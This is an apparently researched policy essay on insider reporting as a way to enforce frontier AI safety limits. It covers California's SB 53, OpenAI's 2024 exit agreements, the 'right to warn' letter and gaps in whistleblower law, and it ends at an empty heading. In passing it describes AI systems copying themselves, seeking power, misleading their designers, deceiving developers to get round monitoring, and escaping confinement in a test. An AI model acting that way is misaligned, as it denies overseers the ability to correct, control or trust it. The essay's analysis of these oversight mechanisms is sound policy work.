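# Whistleblower protections and insider reporting as enforcement of frontier AI limits

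## What insider reporting is and which AI limits it is meant to enforce

Insider reporting, usually called whistleblowing, is the disclosure of a breach or danger by someone who works, or once worked, inside the organisation responsible. It is an established enforcement tool in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties through its whistleblower programme between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to apply the same tool to AI companies, whose employees are often the only people outside management who know whether the company keeps to its safety limits. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the reporter. Retaliation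 is any such punishment, from dismissal to loss of equity.

The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Each law defines the term differently. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Microsoft's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, according to the extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Microsoft also offers staff a channel for raising concerns about how it carries out the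 framework.

### Other ways that news gets out

An incident report comes from the company itself. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The weakness is that the developer, which has the most to lose, decides whether there is an incident to report.

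An outside audit removes that conflict of interest, but auditors depend on what the company and its staff show them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves in front of outsiders checking whether a developer follows its own framework, partly because they fear breaching confidentiality agreements.

An employee who resigns in protest shows the public that they object to something, but nobody can investigate it unless they also say what happened. An anonymous leak to the press is harder to distinguish from an insider report, since both can contain the same facts. They differ mostly in who receives them. A newspaper cannot order a company to hand over its records, and an official who reads the story cannot easily question the source. The leaker may also have less legal protection, because SB 53's own protection covers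 disclosures to certain officials and superiors but not to journalists.

In practice, people move from one route to another. Half of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it.

### Limits in law, company promises and red lines

Very few laws restrict what frontier developers may build. SB 53 does not ban any capability, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments and avoid making materially false statements about either. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

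The more specific limits are the ones companies write for themselves. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company can release a model without following its own safety protocol, and so create a clear risk, while breaking no law. Many whistleblower statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking, so an insider who reports such a release may have no protection. SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each company still chooses what its framework contains, and can rewrite it provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

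Red lines are absolute limits that scientists and campaigners want governments to adopt internationally. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out systems that

- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help;
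- take actions that unduly increase their own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of this.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly, asks governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the Chinese developer Z.ai, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither document binds anyone, so an employee who saw a system cross one of these lines would have to find a domestic law that covered it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, addresses this problem by protecting people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or prohibited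 training, and by making mistreatment of them a violation of the treaty.

The same danger can lead to a different breach at each of the three levels. For example, a red line forbids a model from being capable of helping with biological weapons. In its framework, a company typically promises to test for that capability. The law may require only that the company keep its promise and tell the truth. An insider therefore has to notice different things depending on the limit, and noticing a missing test is very different from noticing a dangerous model.

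### Why outsiders miss breaches before release

Once a company sells a model, customers complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a model in use only within the company gives off none of these signals. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, add that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never leave. Anthropic, for example, has described wide internal use of its Mythos model during the later stages of development, a statement that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

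Internal versions can also be riskier than released ones. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read proprietary code or launch training runs. They compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing.

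California's rules leave much of this out of public view. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions to meet opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

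Developers sometimes let outsiders examine their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The news site Transformer therefore slightly overstates the case in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* when it concludes that insiders are likely the only way for the public to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards. But Rein had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company that meant to hide a breach would be unlikely to agree.

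### The five premises of enforcement by insiders

The case for relying on employees is rarely set out step by step. It needs five things to be true:

1. Someone inside the company sees the breach.
2. That person recognises it as a breach.
3. That person reports it.
4. The recipient can check the report and act on it.
5. The prospect of all this deters companies from the breach to begin with.

In a hypothetical case, a large developer promises in its framework to run a weapons-uplift test before its staff use any new model extensively. The test measures how much a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. It takes three weeks and the company is behind schedule, so managers skip it. They give the new model to 400 engineers, and nobody is hurt.

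This company has probably broken the law under SB 53, because it has not complied with its own framework. But it does not have to report the missing test to the state as a critical safety incident, because such an incident requires either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The quarterly summary does not have to mention the test either, since it covers only assessments that took place. California therefore has no obvious way to find out unless an employee reports it.

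Legal protection for reporters makes no difference unless someone sees the breach. In this case, the engineers who use the model may not know that the company owed a test, but the small team that runs such tests knows that it did not run this one. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were insiders, and at least 90% had a general grasp of the wrongdoing. This evidence is limited because the sample includes only people who saw something and reported it successfully, so it doesn't show how often nobody saw anything. Companies can divide work so that few employees know the whole, and automation may reduce the number of witnesses further. When a model works for hours without human direction, or changes training code that no expert reviews, there may be no employee who sees what it does. The extreme case is the last item on the IDAIS list, a system that consistently misleads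 its own designers, who by definition would have nothing to report.

A breach can be hard for employees to recognise. The promise applied to "extensive" internal use, and it is unclear whether use by 400 engineers is extensive or only a pilot. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 itself leaves "extensively" undefined. The company may also have changed the framework last week, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, the version on its website may not be the one in force. Beri and Baker expect violations of AI rules to be unclear in this way, and suggest an advice service that would tell employees whether they have reasonable cause to report. If employees cannot recognise a breach, some will keep quiet in good faith, while others will report permissible conduct.

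Even if a member of the testing team is sure, she still has to decide whether to report. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation, and reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. These figures are ranges because the facts were unclear in some cases. At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 47% felt social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. All of them reported anyway, so we can learn little from these figures about people whom fear kept silent. AI employees face additional pressures because pay is very high and the field is small enough for reputations to spread.

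Secrecy can help insiders report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers having all employees visit an outside verifier for equal lengths of time, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out, but notes that this may be impractical for firms the size of the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 staff. If insiders cannot report without being noticed, a company can have dozens of witnesses and still face no consequences.

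Next, the report must reach someone who can investigate it and act on it. The skipped test is a fairly easy case, because an investigator needs only to find the date on which the engineers got access and confirm that the test never took place. Settling a claim that the company ran the test carelessly would take far more expertise. The office receiving reports also needs enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics cited by Beri and Baker say 30 to 50 staff sift them. An AI office would presumably receive fewer tips, but it would need people who can read test logs. It would also need the legal power to act. If the company had broken only a voluntary promise, with no law like SB 53 behind it, an official could confirm the whole report and still have no penalty to impose. The report would then probably change nothing, and colleagues would learn that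 reporting is pointless.

Deterrence is what would turn all this from detection into enforcement, and simple arithmetic shows how much it asks. Let *p* be the chance that a breach ends in a penalty. It is the product of the chances that the first four premises hold, each given the ones before it. If each holds four times in five, *p* is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If each holds half the time, *p* is about 6%. Let *q* be the chance that a company which obeyed the rules suffers the same penalty because of a false report, *L* the total loss from a penalty and *g* the gain from the breach. On money alone, the company has reason to obey only if

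(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *g*

Beri and Baker explain that *q* matters because a company that expects fines whatever it does has no reason to comply. But *L* is the bigger problem, because SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. With *p* at 41% and no false reports, the expected fine for skipping the test is about $410,000. Three weeks' head start with a frontier model could easily be worth more. Most of the deterrence would have to come from other consequences, such as lost customers, lawsuits or political trouble, which depend on the public finding out.

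If deterrence fails but the other four premises hold, insider reports still have some value. The company can run its test late, and little is lost if the model turns out to be harmless. But a report after the event comes too late to enforce the limit if the breach is irreversible, such as when a model has already copied itself beyond the company's control.

### Protecting the reporter or obliging the company

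Western law mainly addresses the third premise. It tries to make reporting safer for employees by forbidding retaliation and voiding contracts that impose silence, then leaves the decision to them. Chinese rules mainly require the company to report to the state, so they depend less on an individual's courage and more on the company's willingness to incriminate itself. The two approaches overlap, since SB 53 also requires incident reports from companies. In the case of the skipped test, a protected employee can report it even though no duty to notify the authorities covers it. Under a system built on company reporting, the authorities would learn of it only if the rules required notice of a missing test and the managers who skipped the test sent that notice.

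## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the silence it protested

Legal protection for AI insiders became a political issue in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

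### OpenAI's exit agreements

Most technology companies make staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which stops them from revealing what they learn at work. A non-disparagement agreement also restricts opinions. Someone who has signed one may not criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts.

OpenAI put its non-disparagement clause into a "general release", the document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed the leaked documents in *OpenAI Fallout*. The original contract allowed people 60 days to sign, but OpenAI gave at least one of them only seven, and its lawyer discouraged that person from consulting their own lawyer. The company extended the deadline when people pressed. When they objected to losing equity, it threatened instead to exclude them from tender offers, in which a private company lets shareholders sell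 their shares. Shares are worth little to an owner who can't sell them, so this threat could be almost as effective as confiscation. A specialist in employment agreements told Mowshowitz that most of this was standard practice, except for the seven-day deadline and the use of a release of claims to impose lifelong silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to research AI governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million. In an online discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He took on no new duty of silence when he left, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. Leopold Aschenbrenner,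 a researcher whom OpenAI fired that spring, says he also refused to sign and gave up equity worth close to $1 million, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published more documents, which showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers allowing OpenAI to take equity back and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed exit papers with the old language as late as 29 April. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but the incorporation papers show that the power to take equity was in the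 company's basic legal documents and not only in a form the personnel department sent.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to a CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles's website. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and to release former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. After five senators asked about the matter that summer, Kwon pledged in writing that OpenAI would not enforce such agreements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

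The retreat left some former employees unsure what they were allowed to say. *OpenAI #8* collects comments from several of them. William Saunders received an email in which OpenAI wrote only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left open the possibility of enforcing it later. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was properly released, but realised that he still had no right to reveal that the agreement had existed. He wrote to the personnel department for permission to mention it. OpenAI also kept control over who could sell shares. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million worth, while current ones could sell $10 million. When the senators asked whether OpenAI would give up the power to bar people from these sales, it answered only that it would not cancel their equity. Still, about half a dozen former employees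 whom Piper had stayed in touch with all told her that OpenAI had released them, and she was confident that the company had withdrawn the contract widely.

Confidentiality agreements were probably a greater obstacle than non-disparagement clauses. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, pointed out that they already cover any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. She also described informal pressures, since a developer may become less keen to collaborate with a critic or may make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. OpenAI's concessions addressed neither the confidentiality agreements nor these informal pressures.

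### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the SEC about the agreements, and in a letter of 1 July 2024 they urged its chair, Gary Gensler, to act on it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. The rule prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

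The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) adds that the agreements allegedly made employees give up any right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful reports. The whistleblowers also objected that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

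OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, responded that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. This does not settle the complaint, because a contract's wording alone can break the rule. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000, even though the agency knew of no employee silenced by the wording, which KBR had agreed to change. By that standard, it would not matter much that OpenAI never took anyone's equity.

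Senator Chuck Grassley followed up in August by asking Altman for the revised agreements and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). If the agreements required consent, each request would have shown OpenAI who was about to report the company.

Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* objected that the laws behind the complaint cannot protect employees of private AI companies such as OpenAI. This is too broad for Rule 21F-17, which the SEC has enforced against private firms. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. But the group was right that an employee would have to connect a concern about AI safety to a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors.

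### Who signed the letter and what they argued

An open letter had described this limitation four weeks earlier. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues (2024), appeared on 4 June with 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, a count TIME also gave that day. Grassley later called the signatories "OpenAI employees", but only four still worked there. Those four signed anonymously, as did two former employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person working at a frontier developer who signed by name. He said he had nothing to warn about himself but wanted to show that the demand applied to every company. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter separately.

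The signatories say that advanced AI carries serious risks, from misinformation and deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They note that AI companies and governments have acknowledged these risks. They hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can help reduce them, but outsiders would need information to do so. The companies hold much of it, including what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are.

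The signatories do not trust all companies to share this information. Companies have only weak duties to inform governments and none to inform civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories do not believe that special forms of corporate governance are enough to change this. They give no example, but OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

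As long as governments do not oversee AI companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent these employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, the law mainly protects reports of illegal acts, and some fear retaliation. The signatories conclude that companies should promise to let them speak.

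If companies can't be counted on to disclose risks voluntarily, it is not obvious why they would keep a voluntary promise to tolerate people who do. The best answer is probably that this promise is easier to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has hidden a bad test result, but an employee knows when the company has dismissed her and can say so. A company can also write the promise into its contracts, which courts can enforce.

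Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a different complaint, that the group called the company reckless but gave few details. Some of this vagueness was unavoidable, since people who respect their confidentiality agreements cannot disclose what those agreements cover. But without more detail, readers could not judge how much there was to reveal.

### The four principles

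The letter asks each company to make four commitments:

1. It will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
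3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let them raise concerns with the public too, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The commitment on vested benefits seems to cover more than outright cancellation, so a company that kept a critic out of a tender offer would presumably break it. The word "verifiably" matters because an employer that runs its own hotline can often work out who called. OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in April 2024, but according to OpenAI (2026), its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations.

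The signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first, but the promise not to punish public disclosure leaves them free to go public until then. This gives a company a reason to create such a process, because doing so reduces the risk of a leak. Saunders and fellow signatory Daniel Ziegler both defended the letter on roughly these grounds. However, the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, or which concerns count as "risk-related". An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company was proud of its safety record and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Google declined to comment.

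### When a danger breaks no law

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, explained that employees have a right to report illegal activity, but if it is legal to be unsafe, they have nothing to report. How much this gap matters depends on what the statutes cover.

Suppose that in mid-2024 an engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco learns that the company plans to test a new system's hacking ability next Tuesday. The test machine will be connected to the internet, and she has found a flaw in the software that should confine the system. She thinks the system could get out and disable the computers of a nearby hospital. The plan is legal, because no law requires the company to confine such tests and nobody intends a break-in. Her manager goes ahead with it despite the flaw. She writes to California's Attorney General,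 and the company fires her.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates a law or regulation. An employee who is reasonably mistaken is still protected. But she has to believe there is a violation, and this engineer believes only that people may get hurt. Her lawyer might find a statute that the test would breach, but she wouldn't learn whether a court agreed until after she had lost her job.

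Other California rules do not help her much. The state protects staff who complain about unsafe working conditions, but the danger here is to hospital patients, not her colleagues. Some states, including California, also let people sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. California requires that policy to rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation, so she would again have to find a rule that dealt with the danger.

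The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The engineer's employer is not publicly traded. Even at a company that is, such as Google's parent Alphabet, reporting a danger to the hospital would not be enough to protect her. She would have to reasonably believe that someone had committed fraud or broken a securities rule, for example by falsely telling investors in a financial filing that the company ran all hacking tests on isolated machines.

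The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 comes closest to what she needs. It protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law, but it covers only federal employees and job applicants. If she had done the same job at a federal agency, she would have had a good case, because courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is, and she can name the flaw, the day and the hospital. A related statute gives similar protection to employees of federal contractors, which include some AI companies, but it is less clear how far it covers work unrelated to the government contract.

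Kokotajlo would have had a weaker case than the engineer even if he had been a civil servant. He resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as its systems became more capable. Courts would probably have found a worry about the company's general direction over several years too distant and too vague to meet their test. If Congress extended the federal standard unchanged to private companies, it would protect the engineer but might not protect some of the people who signed the letter.

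The law on contracts has a similar gap. California forbids separation agreements that stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but this does not clearly help someone whose agreement stops her discussing a lawful danger. The same law gives employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which a seven-day deadline would normally satisfy. Hilton worried about a more ordinary case than the hacking test. He wrote that OpenAI had a thorough safety framework, but that the teams responsible for it might get too little time to do the work properly and could then complain only to the company. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap by protecting some employees who report serious but lawful dangers.

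### Objections to a right to warn

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that confidential information from a frontier developer can itself be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. His concern was reasonable, because a description of a training method could help a hostile government, and criminals could use proof that a model can help make a weapon to decide which model to steal. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, partly for national security reasons, but exempts disclosures that the law protects.

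One reply is that a disclosure need not be public. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The act would not protect the engineer, because she suspects no violation, but a legislature could extend the same immunity to confidential reports of danger. This would answer most of Achiam's concern about security. The concern would still apply to the letter's fourth principle, under which employees could publish confidential material if their company had no adequate process.

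Mowshowitz sympathises with the signatories but thinks this principle goes too far. He wants companies to adopt the other three and the government to set up an authority that can receive secrets in confidence. He thinks people should break the rules in a true emergency and accept the consequences, though a company should at least not sue or blacklist them. But relying on people to break the rules means relying on sacrifices like Kokotajlo's, and few people will risk most of their savings to give a warning that others may ignore.

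Employees can also be mistaken, or angry about something else. One critic mocked the letter as claiming a right to leak whenever "the vibes are off". An engineer who sees only part of a system may not know that another team has already fixed a flaw, and someone who has just missed a promotion may be quick to see recklessness. Whistleblower law usually handles this by protecting reasonable beliefs and by sending reports to officials who can check them before anyone acts. Federal law for civil servants disregards the reporter's motive, since an aggrieved employee may still be right. If the engineer's flaw proves harmless, the company might lose a few days showing this to an investigator. A false accusation in a newspaper would do far more damage, and the company might be unable to answer it without revealing its own secrets. The letter does not require an employee's belief to be reasonable,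 which is a real omission, but a statute could easily add that requirement.

Achiam's remaining objection was about trust between colleagues. AI companies have long let their staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk, he wrote, on the understanding that they do not share confidential information. If safety researchers reserve the right to break that understanding, product teams will stop inviting them to meetings. This would weaken enforcement at its first step, because the people best able to recognise a breach would no longer be in a position to see it.

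Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She replied that colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches, knowing she might delay them, because they did not want to launch something with a serious flaw and trusted her to be reasonable. But Askell was describing objections she raised inside the company, while Achiam's main fear was disclosure outside it, so her experience answers only part of his argument. A confidential channel to a regulator would probably worry product managers less than a possible leak to the press, though they might still prefer to exclude anyone who could use it. Barnes's recollections suggest that wanting to be trusted can also keep people quiet. She wrote that signing OpenAI's agreement had probably affected her, mainly because she wanted developers to see her as someone who keeps her word and can handle confidential information. If many researchers feel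 this way, the people companies trust with their most sensitive work will often be the least willing to report it.

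## California's SB 53: who may report what, and to whom

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, adds a chapter on AI to the whistleblower rules in California's Labor Code and leaves the general statute, section 1102.5, in place. Employees of frontier developers can therefore make two kinds of protected disclosure. Any employee can report that the company has broken the law, and a smaller group, the covered employees, can also report a serious danger when nobody has broken any law. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the two kinds of report also have different recipients.

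| | Report of lawbreaking | Report of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | A covered employee |
| What they may report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
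| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation | A superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

For both, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

### How a broken promise becomes a broken law

SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful without changing it. The law created new duties, and an employee can report any breach of them. She can tell the Attorney General that her company has concealed a critical safety incident, released a model without the required transparency report, or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this increase in what people can report as the law's major success.

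For safety limits, the most important duty is to follow the company's own framework, because breaking a commitment in it then becomes a violation that any employee can report. In the earlier example, any of the 400 engineers could report the skipped weapons test, whatever their job, even though no legislator decided that such a test was necessary.

Only large developers have this duty. A smaller frontier developer can ignore its own framework without violating SB 53, although it must not make false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it does make one, the Attorney General cannot fine it under SB 53, because the penalty section applies only to large developers. An employee who reported the false statement would be protected, but the report could not lead to a fine under the act.

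Employees may not know whether the law covers their company or, if it does, which group the company belongs to. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Coverage depends on how much computing power went into a model, but the transparency reports the law requires do not have to state that figure.

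The wording of the framework also affects whether an employee can tell if the company has broken it. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the company's danger thresholds and its handling of risks from internal use, but the company need only describe its approach to each. An employee can check whether the company kept a promise to run a named test before release, but can do very little with a promise to "consider appropriate testing". A company that wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to write vague commitments.

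### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Reports of danger are harder to make, because both the danger and the reporter have to fit a definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model

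- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. The law also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

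These conditions exclude some dangers that most people would call catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a criminal gang directing a model to attack a power grid falls outside the definition, however many people die, because a human is in charge. The definition does cover the same gang using the model to make a nerve agent. A model that killed hundreds of people in separate accidents over a year might also be excluded, since no single incident would pass the threshold.

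### Who is a covered employee

A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves.)
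2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not count if the model does this in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 contains two versions of this list. The version above determines what the company must report to the Office of Emergency Services. The Labor Code version, which determines who is a covered employee, also includes theft of or tampering with model weights that causes only property loss. If someone stole a copy of a model and nobody was hurt, the company might therefore have nothing to report to the state, but the employees responsible for preventing the theft would still be covered.

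The Institute for Law & AI suggests that anyone responsible for information security might qualify as a covered employee, which could include a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. The company has to notify covered employees of their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year, so in practice it is the first to decide who is covered. An employee who receives no notice may still qualify, but she would be relying on her own reading of a definition that courts have not yet interpreted.

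SB 53 does not mention former employees, but it prohibits a developer from entering into or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. An exit agreement like OpenAI's, signed while the person still worked there, would probably break this rule if it blocked a report to the Attorney General, though it could still forbid the person to talk to a newspaper.

### Where a report can go

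Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 doesn't make clear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first ambiguity matters little. SB 53 tells the same official to send the state legislature annual summaries of employees' reports, which only makes sense for California's Attorney General, and the US Attorney General is plainly a federal authority anyway. The second is more serious, because an employee could lose her protection by writing to a senator.

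The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list of recipients for reports of danger. A worried employee might well assume that it is, because developers send their incident reports there and members of the public can report incidents to it too. She would be protected for writing to it only if she was reporting a violation of law, since it would then count as a government agency under section 1102.5. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

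Neither protection expressly covers telling the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. SB 53 thus provides part of what the "right to warn" signatories wanted from regulators, but not their fallback of going public when other routes fail.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint, and a director who has received a complaint cannot later claim not to have known about it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees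 in the AI Sector* (2025) describes what the board receives as summaries, but the statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves.

Anonymous reports may be easy to trace in practice. If only 15 people are eligible to use the channel and a report concerns a test that three of them ran, a manager will have a good idea who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the author. SB 53 also does not specify who should run the channel, so the company could assign it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

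A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry can therefore submit it, yet may have no claim if the company works out who she is and dismisses her. This gap is odd in a system meant to encourage early warnings, which are often the least well founded.

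### What happens if the company retaliates

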